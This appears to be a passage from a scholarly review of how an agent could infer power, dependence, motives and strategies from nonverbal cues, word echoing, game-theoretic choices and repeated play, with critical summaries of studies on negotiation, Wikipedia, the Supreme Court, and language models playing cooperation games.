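Dudzik, Columbus and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing Perceived Interdependence in Face-to-Face Negotiations*, tested whether a machine could detect such signs. The data came from 106 sessions with 212 people in pairs, one playing a job applicant and the other a human resources manager. Each pair negotiated eight issues, such as salary and annual bonus, and earned real money for the points they won. At the start, each person knew only their own payoffs.

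The experimenters varied the level of conflict by changing the mix of issues. Every pair had two issues they could trade off against each other. In the low-conflict version, both people wanted the same result on five of the other issues and opposite results on one. The high-conflict version reversed these numbers.

The experiment varied power by changing people's outside options. Everyone started with an option worth 40% of an even split. Thirty seconds into the second of three five-minute phases, one person in a third of the pairs learned that their option had risen to 60%, and in another third, one person learned that theirs had fallen to 20%. The remaining pairs kept their original options.

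After each phase, both people filled in the short scale, which gave 632 usable recordings with ratings. The researchers split the ratings into two classes, high (above about 3.3 out of 5) and all others. The classifier had to predict the class from a recording of either the rater or their partner.

It worked from measurements that standard software made of each recording:

- **Face:** the strength of 17 facial muscle movements, the direction of gaze, and the position and angle of the head.
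- **Body:** the positions of the neck, shoulders, elbows and wrists.
- **Voice:** 65 acoustic properties of the sound, but not the words.

Together these give 104 measurements at each of 9,000 moments in five minutes. The MINIROCKET method slides a fixed set of 84 short patterns, stretched to various lengths, along the measurements. For each combination, it records how much of the time the match exceeds a threshold, which turns the recording into at least 10,000 numbers. A simple classifier then learns which of these numbers go with high ratings. The researchers tried a linear classifier (ridge) and one that can learn curved boundaries (a support vector machine, or SVM), and tested each only on pairs it had not trained on.

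They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.50 even when one class is much more common.

| Perception | Own behaviour, ridge | Own behaviour, SVM | Partner's behaviour, ridge | Partner's behaviour, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | 0.468 | 0.518 | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| Conflict | 0.528 | 0.568 | 0.552 | 0.542 |
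| Future interdependence | 0.505 | 0.521 | 0.504 | 0.498 |
| Information certainty | 0.493 | 0.485 | 0.536 | 0.538 |
| Power | 0.533 | 0.568 | 0.498 | 0.511 |

The best score was 0.568, for conflict and power from a person's own behaviour. Given 100 high ratings and 100 lower ones, a classifier this good would get about 114 right, against 100 by guessing. Mutual dependence never scored reliably above chance. Dudzik and colleagues say in their discussion that a partner's behaviour can help predict future interdependence, but their results don't support this. Predictions of future interdependence from a partner's behaviour scored 0.504 and 0.498, and the only score significantly above chance came from a person's own behaviour.

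Even these modest scores may be less certain than they look. Three of the four scores for mutual dependence were significantly *below* chance, although a classifier that has learned nothing should score about 0.50. This suggests the significance tests were too lenient. They compared repeated splits of the same 106 sessions, which can't be used to estimate how much the scores would change with different negotiators.

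The classifier may have failed on mutual dependence partly because only 71 of the 632 ratings fell in the lower class, as nearly everybody in a job negotiation thinks that the outcome depends on both sides. Dudzik and colleagues doubt that this imbalance explains everything, since the classifier did better on power, where the ratings were also unbalanced, than on future interdependence, where they were balanced. Another possible reason is that the camera missed most gestures. The software had low confidence in elbow positions in 86% of frames and in wrist positions in 76%, so it would often have missed crossed arms, for example.

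The classifier was predicting what people reported rather than the structure the experimenters had set up, so it could have scored perfectly on conflict while being wrong about which pairs had the high-conflict version. An agent needs to tell real conflicts from imagined ones, and it couldn't do that from these predictions alone.

### Echoed function words

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, looked for signs of power in the small words that people use without thinking. They counted eight classes of function words: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, prepositions, quantifiers, and personal and impersonal pronouns. If one speaker uses a word of class *m* and the other replies, the second speaker's echoing is

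$$C^m = P(\text{reply has } m \mid \text{remark has } m) - P(\text{reply has } m)$$

Suppose a lawyer replies to 100 remarks by a judge and uses a quantifier such as "many" in 50 of the replies. The judge used a quantifier in 40 of the remarks, and 28 of the lawyer's replies to those 40 also contain one. The lawyer's echoing score is 28/40 − 50/100, or 0.2. The formula subtracts the lawyer's own overall rate, so using quantifiers often does not by itself raise the score.

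The hypothesis that people with less power echo more held in 50,389 exchanges from 204 US Supreme Court cases, where lawyers echoed the Justices more than the Justices echoed them. It seemed to fail in 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors, because administrators echoed other people more than ordinary editors did, even though editors echoed administrators more than they echoed ordinary editors.

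Promotions explained the contradiction. Future administrators echoed more than others even before their election, which suggests that people who echo a lot are more likely to seek promotion and get it. After promotion, the same people echoed less and others echoed them more. An agent that compared two strangers' echoing could mistake a sociable person for a less powerful one, so a change in one person's echoing is a better sign of power.

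Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also looked for power that comes from dependence, with status held roughly constant. Lawyers echoed Justices who later voted against them more than they echoed Justices who voted for them, and the unfavourable Justices echoed the lawyers less than the favourable ones did. The researchers reason that a lawyer depends more on a Justice who still needs convincing. But the unfavourable Justices also disagreed with the lawyer, so the extra echoing could equally signal opposition. A lawyer arguably depends most on an undecided Justice, and hardly at all on one who will never change sides.

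To test whether the cue works in new settings, they trained classifiers to pick the higher-status member of a pair. The table shows the percentage of correct picks; guessing would get 50%.

| Cues | Trained and tested on Wikipedia | Trained and tested on court | Trained on court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing | 57.7 | 70.4 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
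| Function-word frequency and length | 59.2 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| All words | 51.4 | 99.5 | 45.2 | 40.1 |

The classifier that used every word was almost perfect in court, where phrases such as "Your honor" identify the lawyers, but it did worse than chance when trained in one setting and tested in the other. Only echoing did better than chance in both directions, and only slightly. In an informal test, two people who knew Wikipedia well were right on about 70% of the Wikipedia pairs.

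Much of this apparent echoing may be an effect of how long the remarks are. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, reanalysed conversations from the same two sources and pointed out that long remarks tend to get long replies, which are more likely to contain any given class of word. If each word has a 5% chance of being a quantifier, a 10-word remark contains at least one quantifier 40% of the time, and a 50-word remark 92% of the time. If remark and reply are both 10 words long in half the exchanges and both 50 words long in the other half, the formula gives an echoing score of about 0.1 even though nobody is copying anyone's words.

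Gao and colleagues measured how much the use of a word class in a remark helps predict its use in the reply, then repeated the measurement accounting for the reply's length. For lawyers replying to Justices, the link shrank to about a fifth for articles and auxiliary verbs, and to less than a sixth for impersonal pronouns. For Justices replying to lawyers, it almost vanished for five of the eight classes. The difference between the two directions, the supposed sign of power, also became much smaller.

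Some echoing remained, especially for personal pronouns in court. Matching the length of somebody's remarks may itself be a sign of having less power, and Gao and colleagues found that differences in length matching could account for the differences in echoing. An agent should at least measure length separately. It should also be careful when measuring echoes of its own messages, because if they are all long enough to contain an article, the formula always gives zero for articles, however its partner replies.

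### Reading the whole transcript

Dudzik and colleagues covered five perceptions but ignored the words people used, while Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues covered only power and ignored the content of what people said. Neither method estimates all the dimensions from a transcript. An agent could at least attempt this with a language model, which can identify an outside option, its drawbacks and the speaker's priorities in a sentence such as "we have another offer, but we'd have to start in March".

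The courtroom result shows one way this inference could go wrong. A language model already knows that a Justice outranks a lawyer, so it could name the more powerful speaker from the job titles alone. That answer would be right about status but wouldn't show how much this lawyer depends on this Justice. In the daily-life studies, titles of this kind were almost no guide to the structure of a particular situation.

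Some facts may also leave no trace in what people say. In the job negotiations, a person who learned privately that their outside option had halved in value would have good reason not to mention it. The transcript would then be better evidence of what that person wants the other side to believe than of who needs the deal more.

The nearest human benchmark comes from Gerpott and colleagues, who had six trained raters score 514 written descriptions of situations and compared their average scores with those of the people involved. The correlations were 0.61 for conflict, 0.59 for power, 0.56 for mutual dependence, 0.37 for information certainty and 0.29 for future interdependence. The task was easier than reading a transcript because the writers were trying to explain the situation, and each had set out to describe one that was high or low on a particular dimension.

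The raters agreed about future interdependence nearly as well as they did about power and conflict, but their ratings of it matched the participants' own reports much less closely. A language model could likewise give a transcript the same rating every time and still be wrong. Its ratings need checking against each participant's separate report and, where the payoffs were set or recorded, against the actual structure of interdependence.

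## Inferring interests and motives from choices

Choices are often better evidence of people's interests than their facial expressions or wording, because choosing one thing usually means giving up another. If a team leaves a free microscope slot at 3 a.m. unused and pays a commercial laboratory for an afternoon, the afternoon is probably worth at least the fee to that team. In this kind of reasoning, called inverse inference, the observer assumes that people choose roughly what serves them and works back from their choices to their payoffs, motives or alliances. The conclusion depends on that assumption and may be wrong if, for example, the team didn't know about the free slot.

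### From choices to payoffs

When several parties interact, their choices also depend on what they expect of one another, so the observer must also make assumptions about those expectations. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) assumes that the players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by being the only one to switch actions. Each equilibrium implies inequalities that the payoffs must satisfy. For example, if two players always defect, each must get at least as much by defecting against a defector as by cooperating with one.

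That inequality rules out very little. It holds in the prisoner's dilemma (1 is more than 0), and its equivalent holds for two stag hunters who always hunt hare (3 is more than 0). We can't infer from it what happens when the partner cooperates, because the partner never did. It would even hold if every payoff were zero. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, point out that all-zero payoffs fit any equilibrium. They therefore estimate the whole set of payoff tables that fit the observed play, which users can narrow down if they know something else about the game, such as that it is symmetric.

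Rare actions make inference harder. In an exact equilibrium, any action that a player uses, however rarely, must be exactly as good for that player as its other chosen actions, while an action it never uses can be far worse. The observer therefore has to distinguish unused actions from rarely used ones, and an action that a player uses 1% of the time has a 5% chance of not appearing in 298 rounds. Barbara and colleagues prove that in the worst case no amount of data is enough. The problem becomes solvable if the observer can assume that players use each of their chosen actions with some minimum frequency, or that they play only approximately in equilibrium.

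Mistakes can actually help. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, replace perfect rationality with a noisy-choice model for games in which one player moves first, after earlier work that assumed perfect rationality had produced mostly negative results. In the usual noisy-choice model, a player who would gain *g* by defecting still cooperates with probability

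$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta g}}$$

where β measures how careful the player is. With β = 1, a player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 27% of the time when it expects defection and 12% when it expects cooperation. An observer could work back from these rates to the gains of 1 and 2, but only if it knew β. A careless player with a lot at stake and a careful one with little at stake can behave identically.

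Kuleshov and Schrijvers also show that an observer who knows which players can affect which others can efficiently find payoffs that fit an equilibrium in most standard families of games, even with many players. An agent trying to find out who depends on whom has to infer those links as well, which makes the problem NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Two games with the same choices

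Even unlimited data about selfish choices in single rounds would not reveal all of the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, subtracting 1.75 from each player's payoff when their partner cooperates and adding 1.75 when they defect removes partner control.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.75, 3.25 |
| **Defect** | 3.25, 1.75 | 2.75, 2.75 |

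Defecting still earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. A selfish player therefore defects in both games, and the noisy player above makes the same mistakes at the same rates. But both players now do better if both defect (2.75 each) than if both cooperate (1.25 each), so there is no longer a dilemma. Each player's dependence has fallen from 85% to 10%, and the correlation between their payoffs has risen from −0.69 to +0.10. An observer who saw only selfish choices in single rounds could not tell whether mutual defection was a bad outcome for the players or the best one available.

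The two games differ only in the nonstrategic part of the payoffs, which cancels out when a player compares its own two actions. Candogan and colleagues call such games strategically equivalent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, state the limit for any number of players. If $U_i$ is player *i*'s payoff and $W_i$ is any function of the other players' actions $a_{-i}$, then no record of behaviour can distinguish $U_i$ from

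$$\tilde{U}_i(a) = U_i(a) + W_i(a_{-i})$$

This is true in their setting even if the observer can pay players for their actions.

Zhang and colleagues consider strategic equivalence sufficient for most practical purposes, such as finding equilibria or steering players towards a chosen outcome, but it isn't sufficient for choosing that outcome. If an agent paid both players to cooperate, each player's payoff, excluding the payments, would rise from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma but fall from 2.75 to 1.25 in the other game.

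### Evidence that could separate them

The proof relies on the players being selfish. If each cared about the other's payoff as much as its own, both would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but defect in the second game, where the combined payoff is 2.5 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 5.5 if neither does. An observer who knew that they cared this much could identify the game from a single round, but one who didn't know their motives would need other evidence.

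| Evidence from a selfish player | Prisoner's dilemma | Partner control removed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay needed to cooperate with a cooperator | 2 | 2 |
| Response to a binding deal in which both cooperate instead of both defecting | Accepts (3 instead of 1) | Refuses (1.25 instead of 2.75) |
| Most a defector would pay a defecting partner to cooperate | 4 | 0.5 |
| Effect on a cooperator if a cooperating partner defects | Loses 3 | Gains 0.5 |
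| Reason to cooperate over many rounds | Possible | None |

Zhang and colleagues run the kind of experiment in the first row. Past payments continue to affect what learning agents do, so the experimenter can't just raise a payment until the agent switches. Instead, the experimenter keeps adjusting the payments to hold down the agent's total reward, while the agent keeps trying to raise it. The process settles where the payments exactly cancel the differences in payoff between the agent's actions, so the average payments reveal those differences. The number of rounds required grows only polynomially with the number of action combinations. But the experiment would give a result of 2 in both games.

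To detect partner control, the experimenter has to find out what the *partner's* action is worth to the player, and can do this with an offer of payment. A defecting partner loses 1 by switching to cooperation in either game, so any payment between 1 and 4 for switching would suit both sides in the prisoner's dilemma, but no payment would in the second game. A booking assistant could similarly ask what the other team would give in return for a particular slot.

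Asking questions is easier, but the answers may not be honest. A selfish player in the second game still gains 0.5 if it defects while its partner cooperates, so it has a small incentive to pretend that it wants mutual cooperation. Reactions to harm can be dishonest too, since people can complain for effect. An agent shouldn't harm anyone just to see how they react, but it can learn from accidents, such as a cancelled booking that the other team turns out to welcome.

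In repeated play, steady cooperation between selfish players points to the prisoner's dilemma rather than the second game. In the second game, each player can guarantee itself an average of 2.75 by defecting, and no pattern of play that includes cooperation gives both players that much. Steady defection could come from either game, because mutual defection is also stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

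Longer interactions can reveal partner control because a player's action today may change what its partner does tomorrow. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out what data an observer would need to infer the firms' payoffs. In the smallest case, where the market has two possible states and two firms each have two actions, the observer needs data on three different patterns of behaviour by the rival. If the payoffs could take any form, it also needs data from two settings in which the firms' actions change the market in different ways. More of one kind of variation can't make up for a lack of the other.

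The rival's behaviour also has to vary by a useful amount. A rival that enters a market 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time provides three patterns, but payoffs estimated from such small differences would be almost useless. With a single rival, differences a tenth as large require about a hundred times as much data. Liu and Lin checked records of 2,204 route-quarters (one airline route for three months) involving American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest's behaviour varied little, as it was active in 95.4% of them. Of the parts of American's payoff that depended on Southwest, even the best-measured had an uncertainty interval of 52.7 units, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. The behaviour of two parties with a settled routine may similarly reveal very little about how much they need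 each other.

### Who is on whose team

An observer who already knows the payoffs can focus on motives and alliances. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring who is working with whom from a few moves. The method builds hypotheses about these relationships from two kinds of planning. A player acting alone picks its own best response and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Players on a team choose the plan that maximises their total reward, as if one person controlled them all, and each then carries out its part. By combining and nesting these plans, the method can also represent hypotheses such as "A is responding to B and C, who have teamed up against A".

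For each hypothesis, the method calculates how likely every move would be, with better moves being more likely, and then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose a step towards a stag has a 60% chance if B is in a team with C and a 20% chance if B hunts alone. Starting from even odds, one such step raises the probability of a team to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. If B then turns towards a hare, and this has a 5% chance in a team and a 60% chance alone, the probability falls to 43%. (These figures are only an illustration.)

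Shum and colleagues compared the method's judgements with those of 37 people, who watched three hunters move around a grid containing two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20 points, but at least two hunters had to catch it together and share them. At three moments in each of nine scenes, people rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating. The method's answers were close to theirs, whether all three hunters were working together, only two were, or none were. Like people, it revised its estimates when a hunter who had seemed to be helping to corner a stag went for a hare at the last moment. People's judgements were generally less confident than the method's, and in one scene they recognised a team sooner, perhaps because they expected cooperation from the start.

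This is good evidence that the method resembles how people reason about these scenes, but a simpler rule might have done well too. Hunters on the same team head for the same stag, so an observer could work out most of the teams just by noticing which hunters are converging. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that they need tests in which this shortcut fails. Their method also requires a lot of computation as the number of agents grows.

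The results aren't strong evidence of goodwill either. Half a stag is worth 10 and a hare only 1, so a selfish hunter who trusts the others to turn up will also go for the stag. Being on a team here means following a joint plan. To find out whether its teammates would make a sacrifice for it, an agent would need a situation where they are tempted to act selfishly, such as a prisoner's dilemma.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

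Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that infers motives in order to decide whom to help. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility function is

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j \, B_{ij}(U = U_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of another player *j*, and $B_{ij}(U = U_i)$ is the agent's probability that *j* shares its utility function. The agent values *j*'s payoff as much as its own if it is sure that *j* is another Reciprocator, and not at all if it is sure that *j* isn't.

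In the basic version, the other possible types are Selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and Altruistic players, who value everyone's payoff equally. The agent starts with a probability of 50% that a stranger is a Reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types. After player *j* takes action $a_j^t$ in game $G^t$, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$B_{ij}^t(U) \propto P(a_j^t \mid U, G^t, B_{ji}^t) \; B_{ij}^{t-1}(U)$$

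The first factor on the right is the probability that a player with utility function *U* would take that action. It allows for the possibility that the player intended something else.

In the give-or-keep game, a donor can give up 1 so that the other player gains 3, or do nothing. Giving is worth 3*B* − 1 to a Reciprocator, where *B* is the probability it assigns to the other player also being a Reciprocator, so it gives whenever *B* is above one third. Suppose Alice is the donor and Bob knows nothing about her. Alice would want to give if she were Altruistic or a Reciprocator, and to keep if she were Selfish. If she has a 2.5% chance of doing the opposite of what she intends, Bob's beliefs change as follows.

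| Alice's type | Before | Chance that she keeps | If she keeps | If she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% |
| Altruistic | 25% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 33.1% |
| Selfish | 25% | 97.5% | 92.9% | 0.8% |

For example, the 4.8% is 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125, divided by the total probability that Alice keeps, 0.2625. (The paper's printed formula gives the unintended action half this probability, which would make the update slightly stronger.)

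Suppose Alice keeps and it is now Bob's turn. If Bob is a Reciprocator, giving is worth 3 × 0.048 − 1 = −0.86 to him, so he keeps too. To work out whether he is selfish or only responding to her, Alice has to consider what he believes about her, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end. The usual solution is to stop after a fixed number of levels, but this takes a lot of computation and can make the beliefs unstable.

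Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by using common knowledge. Alice and Bob both saw Alice keep, and each knows that the other saw it. Alice therefore estimates Bob's beliefs by working out what an outsider would believe after seeing only what she and Bob both saw. The outsider would put the chance that Alice is a Reciprocator at 4.8%, and would expect a Reciprocator in Bob's position to keep. Bob's decision to keep therefore raises Alice's estimate of the probability that he is a Reciprocator from 50% to 66.1%. If she had given first and he had then kept, her estimate would have fallen to 4.8%.

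The same reasoning lets the pair recover if Alice is a Reciprocator who kept by mistake. After Bob refuses to give, she thinks he is probably a Reciprocator, so she gives at her next turn. This brings Bob's estimate of the probability that she is a Reciprocator back to exactly 50%, and he gives as well.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in simulated evolution, where players tend to copy types that earn more. Most of these simulations used a population of ten and generated a new game for every interaction, with different choices, costs and benefits, so that no type could rely on a rule made for one game. When pairs interacted privately, Selfish players did best if each pair met fewer than three times, but the Reciprocator became the most common type if they met three or more times. With nine meetings, it stayed ahead of Selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions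 were accidental.

The Reciprocator also succeeded when players never met the same partner twice, provided that others could observe enough of their actions. But even when everyone was watching, Selfish players took over once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions. Players using the common-knowledge method assume that everyone saw the same thing, so they don't realise when these errors have left them with different beliefs.

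In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with well-known fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The Reciprocator was the most common type in nearly all the settings where cooperation survived. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down once more than about 10% of actions were accidental, while the Reciprocator tolerated two to three times that rate.

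These results support inferring motives instead of reacting only to the last move. But the Reciprocator had an advantage, because its list of possible types included every type in the tournament. Its formula also gives no weight to a player it has identified as Altruistic, so despite its name, it would stop making sacrifices to help someone who would always help it.

The Reciprocator is given the payoffs of every game and infers only motives. If those payoffs were wrong, it could misjudge a partner. Suppose Bob thinks he and Alice are in a prisoner's dilemma, but they are actually in the version without partner control. Alice cares about both their payoffs, and she defects because mutual defection is best for both. Bob takes her defection as evidence that she is selfish, and he becomes more certain with each further round.

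People's motives also fall into more than three types. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models people's choices with separate weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. It warns that people may cooperate more because they expect to meet again, which makes repeated games a less pure measure of altruism than a single dictator game. Repeated interactions can therefore show an agent more about how people depend on each other but make their motives harder to infer.

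### Recognising strategies

An agent could identify the rule a player seems to follow without inferring why the player follows it. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried this with language models playing the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. They trained classifiers on artificial games to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When 5% of the moves were random errors, the best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, was still about 94% accurate.

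Huynh and colleagues then applied this classifier to the language models' games and kept only the labels it gave with more than 90% confidence. The most common label was win-stay, lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%), and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%). All four models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the percentages.

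An observer can recognise a player's strategy only if the game gives the player a chance to reveal it. If both sides cooperate in every round, three of the four strategies produce identical moves. The next table shows what happens when the partner defects once, in round 3 (C is cooperate and D is defect).

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | C | C | D | C | C |
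| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |

Round 4 separates unconditional cooperation from the two conditional strategies, and round 5 separates those two from each other. Without the defection, a classifier that confidently named one of the three cooperative strategies would be relying on something other than the moves. Huynh and colleagues gave ambiguous games every label that fitted, so their percentages partly reflect how often a game fitted more than one strategy.

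Some of the paper's conclusions also contradict each other. The main text reports the most unconditional defection when the prompts were in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. The appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English, and the most unconditional *cooperation* in Vietnamese. The results section describes Llama as favouring win-stay, lose-shift, while the conclusion describes it as often defecting unconditionally. Differences in how the two analyses assigned labels may explain some of this, but an agent shouldn't rely on any of the language effects until somebody resolves the contradictions.

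Even a correct label for a strategy doesn't explain why a player uses it. A player might use tit-for-tat because it cares about partners who cooperate, because it has calculated that the strategy raises its own payoff over ten rounds, or because it has read about the strategy. These players could behave very differently in the last round or with a partner who can't retaliate. The label may also not apply to the same game at different stakes. When Huynh and colleagues divided all the payoffs by ten, GPT-4o defected more, although the incentives were otherwise the same.

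A label such as "always defect" can also hide a misunderstanding. The games counted penalties, so lower scores were better. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes tried to get higher scores when the prompts were in Vietnamese and the penalties were small. An agent that saw only the label might stop cooperating with such a player, even though explaining the scoring could have solved the problem.

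## Adjusting one's own conduct

Once an agent has some idea of the structure of an interaction and the other party's motives, it can adapt its behavior to them instead of following one rule everywhere, such as copying the partner's last move. The argument for adapting has four premises, each of which faces a serious objection: the agent can infer the structure well enough, different structures call for different responses, the agent aims at joint benefit, and others reciprocate.

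### From perception to action

The simulated robot that Wagner and Arkin described in 2008 was an early system that went all the way from perception to action. It worked in six steps:

1. Count the victims and hazards at the chemical spill, and fill in an outcome matrix from these counts.
2. Split the payoffs into own, partner and joint control.
3. Calculate how dependent the robot is, how far the two parties' interests agree, whether they need to exchange or to coordinate, and which of them depends more on the other.
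4. Choose a decision rule from the robot's dependence and the agreement of interests.
5. Rewrite the matrix to fit the rule, for example by replacing the robot's payoffs with the two parties' combined payoffs.
6. Take the action that pays most in the rewritten matrix.

Wagner and Arkin tested nine rules on 3,000 random matrices, with payoffs between 0 and 24, to find out which rule suited which situation. The partner always maximised its own payoff. The table gives the robot's average payoff for the three rules that did best in at least one situation. High dependence means an α of at least 0.75.

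| Situation | Maximise own payoff | Maximise combined payoff | Maximise guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | **13.47** | 12.90 | 13.08 |
| High dependence, interests agree | 15.01 | **16.03** | 14.82 |
| High dependence, interests conflict | 14.27 | 13.40 | **14.79** |

Considering the combined payoff can help even a selfish robot. In the dependent version of the spill, both robots get nothing unless they choose the same task. If both clean up, the autonomous robot gets 1 per hazard and the human-operated one gets 0.5. If both rescue, the human-operated robot gets 1 per victim and the autonomous one gets 0.5. With four victims and three hazards, the autonomous robot would get 3 if both cleaned up and 2 if both rescued, so if it is selfish it cleans up. The human-operated robot would get 1.5 and 4, so it rescues, and both get nothing. The combined payoff is 6 for rescuing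 and 4.5 for cleaning up, so an autonomous robot that maximises it rescues too and gets 2.

The adaptive robot succeeded in 22 of 30 dependent trials, and the selfish one in 12. With three victims and four hazards, cleaning up has the higher combined payoff, but the human-operated robot still goes to rescue. Such mismatches would explain the adaptive robot's eight failures, and a short message between the robots could have prevented them.

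Wagner and Arkin then ran the adaptive robot on 100 sets of 1,000 random matrices. It earned about 14,330 per set, compared with 13,891 for a robot that always maximised its own payoff and 15,464 for one that knew the partner's choices in advance. Knowing the structure of the interaction therefore raised earnings by about 3% over the payoff-maximising robot, while knowing the partner's choices raised them by about 11%. The adaptive robot could have worked out those choices from the matrix by assuming that the partner was selfish. It also calculated which party depended more on the other but never used the result, so it behaved the same way whether it was the stronger or the weaker party.

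### Inferring enough to choose a response

There is good reason to doubt that an agent can infer the structure of an interaction. The best classifier of negotiators' nonverbal behaviour was barely more accurate than guessing, and an agent can't tell the prisoner's dilemma from the version without partner control by observing selfish choices in single rounds. If it confused the two games and arranged mutual cooperation, it could leave both players worse off.

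However, the agent only has to know enough to choose the better response. Suppose that agreement and conflict are equally common among Wagner and Arkin's high-dependence matrices. The best single rule is to maximise the guaranteed payoff, which earns 14.81 on average. A robot that switches between rules earns 15.41 if it always recognises the situation and 14.11 if it always gets it wrong. It comes out ahead if it is right more than about 53% of the time. (The averages have margins of error of about 0.4, so this threshold is rough.)

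The threshold is much higher when a wrong guess would do more harm than a correct one would do good, as when an agent relaxes its precautions with somebody who could take everything. An agent in that position should ask questions first, or begin with a response it can reverse, such as cooperating for one round.

### Why one rule is not enough

Reciprocity is the best candidate for a single rule to use in every interaction, because others can easily predict it and it does well in many repeated games. But it fails in a harmony game, where each player gets a higher payoff by cooperating, whatever the other does. A player that answers defection with defection in that game only lowers its own payoff.

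*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with scripted partners in the harmony game and in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. In the harmony game, three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time, while three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated every time. In one run, GPT-4o wrote that defecting was safer because its partner had a competitive reputation and both had just defected.

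In the prisoner's dilemma, where reciprocity makes sense, the same newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% of the time with an exploitative one. They stopped reciprocating in the harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. This is decent evidence that current models adjust to a game's structure, though a game with one action that is always best is an easy test. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the newer models were also trained differently.

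### Responses for five structures

The properties defined earlier suggest a response to each of five common structures.

| Structure | Response | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Interests align | Coordinate openly | Good, mostly from repeated games |
| Repeated dilemma | Reciprocate | Good, with people, language models and simulated agents |
| Parties care about different issues | Trade across issues | Weak: agents miss such trades, but the remedy is largely untested |
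| The agent holds power | Restrain itself | Indirect: a limit set by the experimenter helped |
| The agent is dependent | Seek commitments or exit | Good for contracts, limited for exit |

Openness also helps in a repeated dilemma, because repetition turns the choice of a long-term plan into a stag hunt. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. Mutual cooperation paid 30 each and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player got 0. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. These are one player's expected totals for two simple plans.

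| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until betrayed** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always defect** | 105 | 85 |

Each plan is the best reply to a partner who follows the same plan, and the cooperative plan is better if the partner is more than about 27% likely to follow it too. People therefore mostly needed a reason to expect cooperation. Without any chat, they cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games in every version, so the chat mainly changed what people did. The sessions without chat took place at a different university, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

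Letting agents message each other doesn't always help. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each patient of a simulated clinic a separate AI agent to arrange urgent appointments. All the agents could read shared patient notes. For four of the five models tested, teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could.

Agents also missed trades in another simulation by the same researchers, in which they arranged a shared food order or lodging for 4 to 16 people. One person made a request that affected what the others could have, such as offering to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less. A single agent serving everybody honoured such requests about twice as often as a team of separate agents. This shows that agents overlook differences in what people want, but it doesn't show that telling them to look for trades would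 solve the problem.

Modest behaviour may not be enough for a powerful agent to promote cooperation. In Borah's shared-pool experiment, GPT-5's subordinates seemed to respond at least as much to what the king could take as to what it actually took. A powerful agent would therefore do better to accept a visible limit that it can't easily remove. The experimenter set the boss's limit, so the result doesn't show that a king would choose to accept one.

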